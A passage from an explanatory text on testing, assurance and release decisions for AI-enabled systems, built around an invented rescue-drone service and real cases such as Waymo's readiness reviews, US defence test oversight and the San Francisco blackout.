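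With so few winter flights available, the team would like to use its summer record as well. Bayesian methods offer a way to do this. They start from a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the team believes about the success rate before the new trials, and update it with the results. A convenient choice is the beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the updated distribution has parameters *a* + *s* and *b* + *f*, and its average is

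(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*).

Earlier successes and failures therefore count just like new ones, unless the team gives them less weight.

Suppose the service succeeded in 480 of 500 summer searches and then in 24 of 30 winter ones. The table starts from *a* = *b* = 1, which treats all success rates as equally likely, and adds the summer record with three different weights.

| Weight of each summer search | Estimated winter success rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 90% |
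|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 3% |
| One twentieth of a winter search | 86% | 19% |
| Same as a winter search | 95% | More than 99.9% |

The winter results are the same in every row. When the 500 summer searches carry full weight, they overwhelm the 30 winter ones, and the service appears almost certain to meet its threshold even though it failed one winter search in five. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that winter and summer have the same success rate, which is what the flights were supposed to test.

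A simple check would reveal the conflict. If the winter rate were still 96%, six or more failures in 30 searches would happen about one time in a thousand. That is a strong reason to give the summer record less weight or drop it. With only five winter flights, one failure would be unremarkable, and the check would offer little protection.

Wach and colleagues propose a more detailed way to carry evidence from one test to the next. They link a cheap prototype drone, a more expensive drone and the real mission in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each link gives the probability of one outcome given another. Testers judge how closely each test resembles the next, which helps determine how much confidence carries over. The article presents the framework without the probabilities or detailed mathematics, so it doesn't show how well the predictions work.

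The links matter as much as the test results. Suppose the drone team expects 96% of its searches to succeed in the lowlands. It assumes that 95% of the searches that succeed there would also succeed on the mountain, as would half of those that fail there. The predicted mountain rate is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 93.2%. If the 95% is really 80%, the mountain rate is 78.8%. The team can find out which figure is right by flying matched searches in both places, but not by flying more searches in the lowlands alone.

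Earlier evidence is most useful for components that the change shouldn't affect. The team can reasonably reuse its summer tests of whether the agent copies coordinates correctly, provided that the agent's version, instructions and inputs are unchanged. It has no similar justification for reusing the detector's summer tests, because the detector must now find people half buried in snow. The team therefore decides before the winter flights how much weight to give the summer evidence for each component, and publishes the results with and without that evidence. If the service passes only with the summer evidence included, the team flies more winter searches.

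## Finding the gaps and deciding what to test next

The drone team has time for only a few more winter flights, so each one should be able to change what the team can claim about the service. The team therefore uses *gap-driven assessment*. It lists the claims that have to be true before anyone relies on the service in winter, records all the evidence that bears on each one, and chooses the next test based on what evidence is missing.

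Teams that start from their existing tests tend to run more tests of the same kind. Running the detector on another hundred stored snow pictures takes one night, but it achieves nothing if the claim about those pictures already has enough support.

### Five kinds of gap

Gaps, the claims that the evidence doesn't support, come in five kinds, and the drone team's list includes one of each.

| Claim needed for release | Evidence so far | Kind of gap |
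|---|---|---|
| The detector finds walkers when ice forms on the lens | None | Condition never tested |
| At night, in snow, with 20 searches open, coordinators send rescuers to the right place | In 3 of 10 simulated searches, a party went to a rock | Test failed |
| The detector finds walkers in ordinary winter clothes | 40 successful flights, all with volunteers in orange jackets | Test unlike real use |
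| The service reports correct positions in real searches | Five reports of a person whom nobody could find afterwards | Result that nobody can judge right or wrong |
| The terrain map stays accurate after each update | One check in September; nobody is responsible for later editions | Component with no owner |

The system has not been tested on ice, and its problem with rocks needs to be fixed. The volunteers wore orange jackets in the tests, so more flights won't show how the system performs with other clothing unless they change what they wear.

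Simulated tests can have the same weakness. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses runs on an easier-to-test system, such as a simulation, to choose scenarios for a target system that is harder to test. The method corrects its predictions after each batch of tests on the target system and counts only failures that occur there. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods, but in two of the four experiments the target system was itself a simulation.

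Results that nobody can judge need their own category. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing driving software in simulation, checks that each result is plausible and repeatable before counting it as a failure. The drone team likewise counts its unresolved searches separately. If 42 of 50 real searches succeeded, three failed and five are unresolved, the success rate for those 50 was between 84% and 94%. That range includes the 90% threshold, so the team needs searches with a known answer, such as searches for volunteers at surveyed positions.

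Someone needs to be responsible for the terrain map before it is tested. The route planner's engineers and the position software's engineers each assume that the other team checks every new edition. If a test found an error now, nobody would have the job of correcting it.

### Known and unknown hazards in road vehicles

Car makers use a related division. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the *triggering condition*, and the system's weakness at telling signs from vehicles is a *functional insufficiency*. The standard also covers remote assistance if it can lead to a hazard, but electronic faults and cyberattacks fall under other standards.

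The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The scenario with the rocks is known and hazardous, because the system failed that test. Ice on the lens is what the standard calls a *potential* triggering condition, because nobody has yet established its effect. The orange jackets are a more dangerous gap, because the team may have classed "walker in snow" as known and safe when a walker in grey is an unknown hazard. A scenario's status stays open while its test result is unresolved. A missing owner is an organisational problem that can leave hazards of any kind unnoticed.

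The two lists don't match completely. A late report may cause the drone mission to fail without creating a hazard, and a broken radio is a fault that falls under another standard rather than ISO 21448. The team's list has to include both problems.

A list of gaps can't include hazards that nobody has thought of. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to evaluate known scenarios, show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous ones is acceptable, and monitor vehicles in service. Automated searches can find some of these unknown hazards. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that flags a simulated layout as unknown and unsafe when the navigation software violates a safety limit there. Engineers can then work on that layout, but they still don't know how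 many unsafe layouts they haven't found. The drone team therefore reserves a fifth of its flights for places and times that mountain rescuers choose without seeing the list of gaps.

### Which gap comes first

The team keeps all its gaps in one register. Each entry gives the claim, the kind of gap, its owner, what would happen if the claim were false, and the result that would close the gap. The team writes down the closing result before it runs the test. The work on each gap then follows the same steps:

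1. Register the gap under the claim it weakens.
2. Rank it by consequence, exposure (the share of missions that meet the condition) and uncertainty about the failure rate.
3. Run the test that the highest-ranked gap needs.
4. Fix any fault the test finds.
5. Repeat every mission that the fix could affect.
6. Close the gap if the result meets the written condition, or carry it forward to the release decision.

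Suppose 2% of missions are night searches, and the system sends rescuers to rocks in 30% of them. These errors add 2% × 30% = 0.6 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or six failures per 1,000 missions. Suppose also that 15% of missions take place at dusk with a degraded radio link, and reports arrive late in 8% of those. The late reports add 15% × 8% = 1.2 points, or 12 failures per 1,000 missions. If all failures were equally bad, the team would start with the late reports.

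Sending a party to climb to a rock in the dark is worse than a late report, because the party is in danger and the walker is still missing. If the rescue service counts one such failure as more than twice as bad as a late report, that problem comes first even though it is rarer. The team records who chose that weight and why.

The rarer problem also comes first under the team's release rule, which requires 90% success in every declared condition. Searches at dusk pass with 92% success, but the night searches succeed 70% of the time, so the team must repair the fault or exclude those nights before releasing the service.

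Uncertainty is another reason to look at the rare condition early. The 30% comes from three failures in ten runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The night searches could add between 0.1 and 1.3 points, and the top of that range is more than the late reports add. Ten or twenty more simulated runs would narrow the range with little effort. Exposure can be uncertain too. Twenty searches at once may be rare over a whole winter but still happen on the night of an avalanche, when all six failures could occur together.

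The fifth step is easy to skip. Suppose the team tries to stop the detector from marking rocks by raising its alarm cut-off from 50 to 65. The old detector would have marked a walker half buried in the snow at dusk who scores 60, but the new one misses them. The team must repeat the dusk searches as well as the night ones. Adding data to close a gap can also invalidate an earlier check. Stefani and colleagues test whether their data match the expected distribution before they test whether all combinations are present, because adding data to correct the distribution also changes the combinations.

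### Writing down the doubts

An *assurance case* is a written argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Engineers also use it to record *defeaters*, which are doubts that could defeat a claim. A defeater can challenge the reasoning even when every test has passed. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that assurance cases often contain unstated assumptions, and that overlooking them can lead to false confidence.

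A useful doubt is specific. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) divides each one into what is wrong, where and why. One of its examples concerns the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The system relies entirely on one set of monitors to detect beam loss, this weakens a particular numbered claim, and the argument assumes that the monitors always give timely warning. The drone team's doubt about clothing takes the same form:

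- What: every volunteer wore orange.
- Where: the claim that the detector finds walkers in ordinary winter clothes.
- Why: the detector may be responding to the colour and not to the person.

An engineer can design a test flight from this, but not from "The snow tests may be unrepresentative." The doubts in that study came from a language model, which produced 171 for two industrial cases. Doubts are now easy to generate, but people still have to judge which ones matter.

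*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives three possible outcomes for a doubt. Evidence may refute it. Evidence may sustain it, in which case the team must change the system or the argument. Or the team may accept it as a residual doubt. The case is incomplete until every doubt has had one of these outcomes. The drone team repeats a set of flights with volunteers in grey and white. If the detector finds them as often as before, the doubt is refuted. Otherwise, the team retrains the detector or withdraws the claim.

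Dismissing a doubt needs as much explanation as raising one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the rationale, assumptions and possible impact, so that reviewers can reopen the question if circumstances change. For example, the team may dismiss a worry about batteries in the cold because no flight lasts more than 25 minutes. If the service later takes on a larger valley, the next engineer can see from the written reason that the worry applies again. The same paper warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to create an illusion of rigour, so it is worth keeping the reasons visible beside any score.

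### Letting each result choose the next test

A simulator can run far more tests than are possible on the mountain, but it still can't test every combination of conditions. *Adaptive testing* uses the results so far to choose the next test, concentrating on conditions where failures seem likely.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares adaptive and random testing on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the testers add errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

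| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | None | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 9 runs (3%) |

Adaptive stress testing trains a second program, by trial and error, to choose the most probable errors that cause a collision. Diffusion-based sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the errors that brought the vehicles closest together. Both methods found collisions where random testing found none, and they used fewer runs, even counting those used for training.

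Adaptive stress testing found more collisions than the diffusion method, but it tended to repeat the same pattern of errors. The diffusion method's nine collisions were more varied and came from more probable errors. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid the collision. The other five were failures of the planner, which its engineers can use to decide what to repair.

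Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) had a similar experience with simulated drones in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*. They trained a small neural network to predict which obstacle arrangements would bring the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. A search guided by these predictions found 375 close passes in 900 simulations (42%), while random arrangements produced 265 in 2,716 (10%). This difference overstates the search's advantage, because the random runs supplied the network's training data and used a different mission. Among the tools in the 2026 comparison, the search produced the most varied obstacle arrangements but some of the least varied flight paths.

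A search can also take consequences into account. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, replayed 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o customer-service agent on 70 airline tasks. They gave each task an impact score *I*, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action. Before each trial, their method draws a plausible failure rate *θ* for every task from a beta distribution, which it updates with the results so far. It then runs the task with the highest

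*V* = *I* × *θ*.

A task with few trials has a wide distribution and sometimes draws a high *θ*, so the method keeps exploring.

With 50 trials, the adaptive method found failures with a total impact of 215.4 out of a possible 250, compared with 62.2 when every task got an equal share of the trials. A much simpler rule, which usually picks the task with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, reached 205.3, so a small team could get most of the benefit with a spreadsheet. The advantage over equal shares shrank as the budget grew. However, these totals count repeated failures of the same task separately, so a handful of tasks could account for most of each total. A team that wants to find different faults should stop repeating a task once it has confirmed the failure.

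### Why the search's failure rate is not the rate in use

Finding a failure proves that it can happen, but a certification authority also needs to know how often the dangerous conditions occur across the fleet. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes this point with the example of an aircraft's terrain warning that sounds too late.

The two rates were far apart for the truck. None of the 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, so we can be 95% confident that the collision rate under random errors is below about 0.15%. The rate under adaptive stress testing was 94.6%, at least 600 times as high. The random runs don't give the rate on the road either, because Warner and colleagues set the errors at the limit a safety specification would permit instead of measuring a real sensor.

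Testers can sometimes correct for the search's choices. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes the standard method, which gives each run *x* the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*),

where *p* is the probability of those conditions in use and *q* the probability that the search chose them. Suppose the drone team's search program puts 120 of 200 simulated missions in the night condition that only 2% of real missions meet. Of these, 36 fail, as do 4 of the other 80, which are a fair sample of all other missions. The raw failure rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Each night run has a weight of 0.02 / 0.60 = 1/30, and each of the others 0.98 / 0.40 = 2.45. The corrected rate is

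(36 × 1/30 + 4 × 2.45) / 200 = 5.5%.

Most of the corrected rate comes from the four failures in conditions the search rarely tried. The estimate is therefore imprecise, and it is only as accurate as the team's figure of 2%. If the search never tries a condition, weighting cannot account for failures there. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury accordingly warn against treating a task with few trials as verified safe, because it is unexamined.

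### How a shrinking list can mislead

The number of open gaps can fall each week even if the service isn't getting safer, so a manager who sees the decline may wrongly conclude that it is.

One is to reword the claim, for example from "finds walkers in snow" to "finds walkers in light snow", which would close the entry without a flight. Narrowing a claim is legitimate, and ISO 21448 includes functional restrictions among its remedies. But the service must then stop flying in heavy snow, as with deleting night from the list of conditions. The team keeps the old wording in the register so a reviewer can see what the claim no longer covers.

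Another mistake is doing the easy tests first. Suppose the register has 42 gaps. Forty can be closed with desk checks, and each adds 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate. The other two are the night searches and the late reports. Closing those forty deals with 95% of the gaps but only 18% of the expected failures. The team should report the expected failures that remain, and list separately the gaps whose failure rate nobody knows. People also misread passes on easy tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) found that audits fixed in advance detected deliberately introduced weaknesses much less often than adaptive audits did, and warns that readers could mistake a pass for robustness.

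Engineers can make a system pass a failed test without fixing the underlying fault, and this is the hardest mistake to notice. If they add the pictures of the three rocks to the detector's training data, it will probably pass the same three searches but may still send rescuers to a fourth rock. The retest should therefore use cases the engineers haven't seen. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable check for errors found in models that predict how an environment will change. The researchers rerun the worst cases with new random seeds, because a search that picks extreme results will pick some that were only bad luck. They then change one condition at a time by a small step to see whether the failure persists under similar conditions.

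The drone team runs the same check before the repair to learn how far the fault extends, and again afterwards on other rocks, slopes and depths of snow. The team considers the gap closed only if the success rate rises on those new cases as well as on the original three.

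## Deciding on release, and when the evidence expires

The drone team has run out of time for test flights, its register still contains open gaps, and somebody has to decide whether the service may fly anyway. Richard and colleagues separate three jobs that people often merge. Testing produces data, and evaluation means judging that data against stated criteria. The *determination* to field a system means weighing that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule, and usually belongs to an authority outside the test organisation.

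The drone team's test lead therefore reports the finding that the service met its 90% threshold in every declared condition except night searches in snow with 20 searches open, that nobody has flown with ice on the lens, and that every volunteer wore orange. The head of the rescue service then accepts or refuses the risk. The head may overrule the test lead's advice but may not edit the finding. If a manager changed "untested in ice" to "low risk in ice", the head would accept the risk of flying in ice without knowing it was untested. US Space Command's 1999 report had a similar flaw because it left out the assumption that six communications systems would work.

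The finding doesn't support release for the whole envelope, but a smaller envelope would deal with two of the gaps. Drones stay on the ground when icing is forecast, and at night in snow each coordinator handles at most five searches, a load at which the service passed its tests. On busier nights the service calls in more coordinators. Adding staff is also a changed condition, so the team repeats the busy-night test with the larger crew, in case each coordinator assumes another has checked a report.

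No restriction on the detector's use can solve the problem with the orange jackets, since most walkers wear something else. Test flights with volunteers in grey would take a week, so the head delays release until the team has flown them. A longer delay would leave people in the cold for longer, because ground parties take more time to reach them. If the detector misses walkers in grey and nobody can repair it this winter, the head should refuse release.

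### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published an unusually full account of how it makes such decisions. According to its company post *Safe to Deploy*, it reviews readiness before it deploys a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds the same standard in UN and EU rules. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for applying the standard.

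| Criterion | What the review examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, weak functions and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Requirements that have not passed their tests, and the risk each one poses |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts started by other road users, compared with a reference driver |
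| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving, stranded cars and unfinished trips |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in set scenarios and in monitored driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
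| Conservative severity estimates | Each escalated bug, judged by the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, each with a deadline |
| Field safety | Monitoring in service, with the option of suspending it |

Some of these criteria cover the driving, and others cover whether engineers have finished the work behind it. "Impeded progress" is the closest to the passenger's mission.

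Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation begins. It has no formula for combining the results and gives no criterion formal priority, so the final judgement is qualitative. That lets reviewers consider evidence that a formula would miss, but it also lets a good result on one criterion make up for a weak one on another. Even so, Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a deployment and restricted one already in service.

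Whoever approves a release also decides how it will happen. Waymo can leave a condition such as denser fog out of the operational design domain, introduce the software to the fleet gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. The cap limits the expected harm when the collision rate is uncertain. If the true rate could be between one and three collisions per million miles, a cap of 500,000 miles keeps the expected number of collisions at or below 1.5.

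Each method has an owner who proposes targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation based on the reports, and a safety board approves the targets and the release. A separate team writes the safety case, which is an assurance case for the whole procedure. Another internal reviewer checks that team's work for bias.

### A new city and a new season

For a new city, Waymo follows a routine that resembles the baseline runs of a staged exercise. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*, which announced driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, describes the steps:

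1. Compare driving in the new city with a proven baseline.
2. Identify local characteristics that affect it.
3. Refine the software where necessary.
4. Validate the result through real driving and simulation, then issue it in a regular software release.

Waymo says each new city needs fewer refinements than the last, but it gives no counts. Since it uses one driving system everywhere, a refinement made for Dallas can also change how cars drive in Phoenix. The criterion on predicted collisions covers such side effects, because reviewers also look for any decline from earlier releases.

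Snow requires more than local refinement. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* describes gathering tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, adapting the system, testing it on closed courses and in simulation, and then limiting service according to local conditions. Those miles are too few to establish a crash rate. Under the rule Kalra and Paddock applied, 50,000 crash-free miles would show only that crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 miles, whereas their benchmark for human drivers was one reported crash in about 526,000 miles. The case for driving in snow therefore depends heavily on simulation and closed-course tests, and on how well they match real roads.

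### What outsiders can check

An outsider can compare Waymo's list of criteria with other companies' methods and check its predictions against its crash record once the cars are in service. Waymo has also published some of its benchmarks, including the reference driver for collision avoidance, which models an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict.

The 2025 paper contains no numerical targets, though. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. That is a reason not to propose an industry-wide minimum yet, but it doesn't explain why Waymo could not publish the targets and scores for one of its releases. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether a release passed comfortably or barely, or whether the board overruled its committee. The safety case reviewers are independent of the testers but not of the company. Under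 the European rules, by contrast, an approval authority examines the manufacturer's evidence.

### What American defence rules require

US defence programmes that mainly buy software normally follow a set of rules called the Software Acquisition Pathway. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether these rules and the related guidance are specific enough for AI. They traced two hypothetical systems, an AI targeting aid and, for comparison, a conventional flight planner, through the planning documents the pathway requires, using the policies listed in November 2025. They rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent.

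For the AI system, only testing was rated "explicit". A programme must write a test strategy explaining how it will show that the software is effective, suitable for its users, compatible with other systems and able to survive attack. The core rules contain much less guidance on what performance is acceptable when a system's outputs vary. That guidance comes from CDAO's supplementary frameworks, which a programme office could overlook.

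Data, cybersecurity, human oversight and maintenance after release were all rated "partial". A government-wide memorandum supports contracts that require continued testing and set standards that new versions must meet before deployment. But neither the memorandum nor the pathway specifies how far performance must fall before a programme has to retrain the model or seek approval again. Lugo and Davis warn that staff may treat a new model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. They want each programme's support plan to define the triggers for retraining, returning to an earlier version and renewing approval.

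One analyst, the author with acquisition experience, made all the ratings, and the study does not go beyond the planning phase. It is evidence of what the guidance contains, but real programmes may do more or less than it specifies.

### Faster fielding or independent testing

The Pentagon's operational test office assesses weapons for Congress and the department independently of the people developing them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing had risen to 45 posts by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended.

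By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier", a faster route for new weapons. Its staff told GAO that the armed services might use that route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

Hegseth's case for speed is that the department should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops who wait for a better system have to fight with the old one, so delay can also lead to deaths. Early use can reveal problems that would not have appeared in any exercise, particularly in software that developers can correct quickly. Hegseth also projected savings of $300 million a year.

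One argument for independent testing is that people who have promised a system by a certain date have a reason to read ambiguous results favourably. GAO also found that the remaining test staff cover more programmes, often outside their own fields, which makes it more likely that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. It reported no confirmed case of this, but that is only mildly reassuring because a smaller office would also find fewer problems.

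Hegseth's argument supports accepting known risks sooner, for example by releasing a system with restrictions while engineers repair a measured fault. It is a much weaker argument for cutting the office that measures the risks, because without its measurements an authority can't tell whether it has reduced or increased operational risk. Involving testers earlier would ease the conflict, because they could find faults before a deadline approaches. GAO made 13 recommendations along these lines in December 2025. The department accepted seven in full and five in part, and rejected one.

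Outsiders have also lost access to the office's public reports, which by August 2026 had been moved behind a login that requires a department-issued card (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that public reports help ensure the department fixes dangerous faults. The official's concern has some force for newly discovered faults, but less for reports that anyone could have downloaded for years. POGO, a watchdog group, has put an archive of the material online.

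In June 2026 the office was still analysing its staffing and workload. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes.

### What makes evidence expire

The drone team lists the events that end the validity of its evidence and names a person to watch for each one.

| Trigger | Example | Evidence that lapses |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the agent's language model | Tests that included the agent |
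| New tool | The agent gains access to road reports | Tests of what the agent reads and does |
| Memory | The agent has stored a winter's reports | Runs that began with much less in memory |
| Topology (who exchanges messages with whom) | A second agent checks each report | Tests of the whole chain |
| Workload | Thirty searches at once instead of 20 | Timing tests and coordinator exercises |
| Location | The service adds a range with deeper valleys | Radio, terrain and detector results for the old range |

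Richard and colleagues endorse a rule that any change to a team of agents, or to how they are connected, requires revisiting the assurance of the whole system.

Memory is the hardest trigger to watch because it changes without an announcement. The team therefore sets approval to lapse on 1 May, even if nobody has noticed a change, and the service needs a new decision before the next winter. When the evidence expires, the service may still work as well as before, but somebody has to show again that the old results apply, or replace them.

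### Three ways to renew it

Repeating every test after every change would leave little time for rescue work. Richard and colleagues describe several ways to renew evidence with less effort, but they report no trials of using them to renew an agent's approval.

One way to check whether the working agent has changed is to keep a *frozen reference copy* of the system, with the approved model, settings and starting memory. At intervals the team gives a sample of live inputs to both the copy and the working agent and compares their reports. The copy must have no way to contact a coordinator. Since agents vary from run to run, the team also compares two runs of the copy. Suppose those runs disagree on 10 of 100 searches. If the working agent disagrees with the copy on 12, there is no sign of a change, but 30 would call for an investigation.

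When the working agent and the copy disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is right, because the working agent may have correctly learned that a path is closed. The comparison also misses any change in the world that makes both agents wrong. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the copy lasts only as long as the supplier keeps the old version available.

Another proposal is to write *screening rules* that determine which evidence remains valid after a declared update. Waymo's practice is a partial precedent, though for cars rather than language-model agents. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes recording, for each new operational design domain, which test scenarios carry over from earlier releases and which are new. The company runs the carried-over scenarios again on the new software. Favarò and colleagues go further and also use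 driving data from earlier versions that "remain behaviorally relevant", but they don't give the rule for deciding relevance, which another team would need. A related idea is a change control plan, in which the authority approves a limited range of future modifications in advance.

The third proposal makes renewed approval depend on the system's behaviour, as in aviation and nuclear power. The drone team could require a new decision if coordinators reject six or more of 50 reports in a week. If they normally reject 4%, there would be a false alarm about one week in 70. If the true rate rose to 12%, the rule would trigger a new decision within two weeks about four times in five. But coordinators who have grown used to approving reports may reject fewer bad ones, so the team also needs to run occasional searches for hidden volunteers.

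Parts of this third approach have been tried. Richard and colleagues cite work in which behaviour monitors detected four kinds of anomaly, including changes in an agent's goals, faster than fixed thresholds did. They also note that few deployed systems look for such drift. Waymo has monitored its cars after approval for years, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this as a check on whether the cars meet the measures used to approve them. For the proposal to work, the service also needs an authority that will withdraw approval when monitoring detects a change.

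### A model update in January

Suppose the drone service gained approval after 103 winter searches with four failures, under the plan that allows five. In January the supplier announces that it will retire the agent's language model on 1 March and offers a newer one. The team reviews its test records.

| Earlier test | Still valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on stored snow pictures | Yes | The detector works before the agent and receives nothing from it |
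| Position software on slopes | Yes | Its inputs and calculation are unchanged |
| Block on forbidden tool calls | Partly | The rules are the same, but the new model may write its calls differently |
| Agent's reports on old detections | No | A different model writes them |
| Number of searches a coordinator can handle | No | Longer or less clear reports take more time to check |
| Rehearsal of the ground-party fallback | Yes | The crew works without the agent |
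| The 103 winter searches | Partly | The inputs to the agent remain useful, but the final results do not |

The team saves the most work in the case in the last row. The agent caused one of the four failed searches. In the other three, something went wrong before the agent received its input. The team can replay the remaining 100 inputs to the new model, because the agent cannot redirect a drone and its wording could not have changed those inputs. The team counts only the first report on each search, since a coordinator acts on one report.

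The new model gets 97 of the 100 right, and in all three errors it reports one walker where the pictures show two. With the three earlier failures, that makes six in 103, one more than the plan allows, and no coordinator has read a report yet. The difference between one error and three could easily be chance, but the test lead reports that the new version hasn't qualified for the approval that the old one had.

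The head of the service keeps the old model for now. Engineers change the agent's instructions so that it counts people separately in each picture, then test it on recordings they haven't used before. If it passes, the coordinators repeat their workload exercise and the team flies a new series of complete searches. In case that work isn't finished by 1 March, the team also prepares a plain form that ordinary software fills in with the coordinates and pictures. The form also changes the chain, so the coordinators practise with it in February.

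## How checked systems fared when conditions changed

The drone service is invented and has no real record, but Waymo's cars have a public one. Waymo says it reviews readiness before each safety-relevant release. Between December 2025 and November 2026, its fleet performed badly in a long power cut, in floods and around closed motorway lanes. During this period, Waymo also reported far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

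### A thousand cars and one power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a blackout across about a third of San Francisco that lasted more than 24 hours in some places, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking.

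Waymo had prepared the cars for dark traffic lights. They treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but a car that is unsure may first ask a remote employee to confirm its plan. The employee advises the car but does not drive it. In its account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and that the requests for confirmation came in a concentrated spike, which created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

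A Waymo product director told city supervisors that the cars had coped at first, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that the remote checks became overloaded as the evening went on. At 4 p.m. the company was still telling journalists that it was serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but the texts published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) suggest that nobody told the mayor straight away.

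Waymo's account gives no figures for the backlog, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly it can grow. If the cars send 60 requests a minute and the staff can answer 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes for an answer. If the rate then drops to 30 requests a minute, the staff need another hour to clear the queue. A fleet one third the size would send 20 requests a minute and have no queue. Success in smaller outages therefore didn't show that the system could handle the requests from a larger fleet.

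Waymo told a city hearing that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If requests came in at a hypothetical 40 a minute, each person would have 1 minute 45 seconds per request. At 60 a minute, allowing the same time per request would take 105 people.

### The exercise that could have shown it

Testing one car at a time would not have revealed the backlog of requests to remote staff, because each car was doing what Waymo had designed it to do. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. A load test of the whole system, including the remote staff, would have revealed the problem. Engineers would simulate 1,000 cars with the traffic signals out across a third of the city,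 and send the cars' requests to the real remote staff at their usual screens. They would then turn off the signals at more junctions until answers took longer than a car can safely wait.

A second run would need a failing mobile network. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when cellular service died, which differs from Waymo's explanation. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or that poor management of the queue may have made the delays spiral. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff have to clear such a jam by freeing the cars in a particular order, and a queue that serves the oldest request first won't do that. An exercise that recorded every request and reply could distinguish between these explanations.

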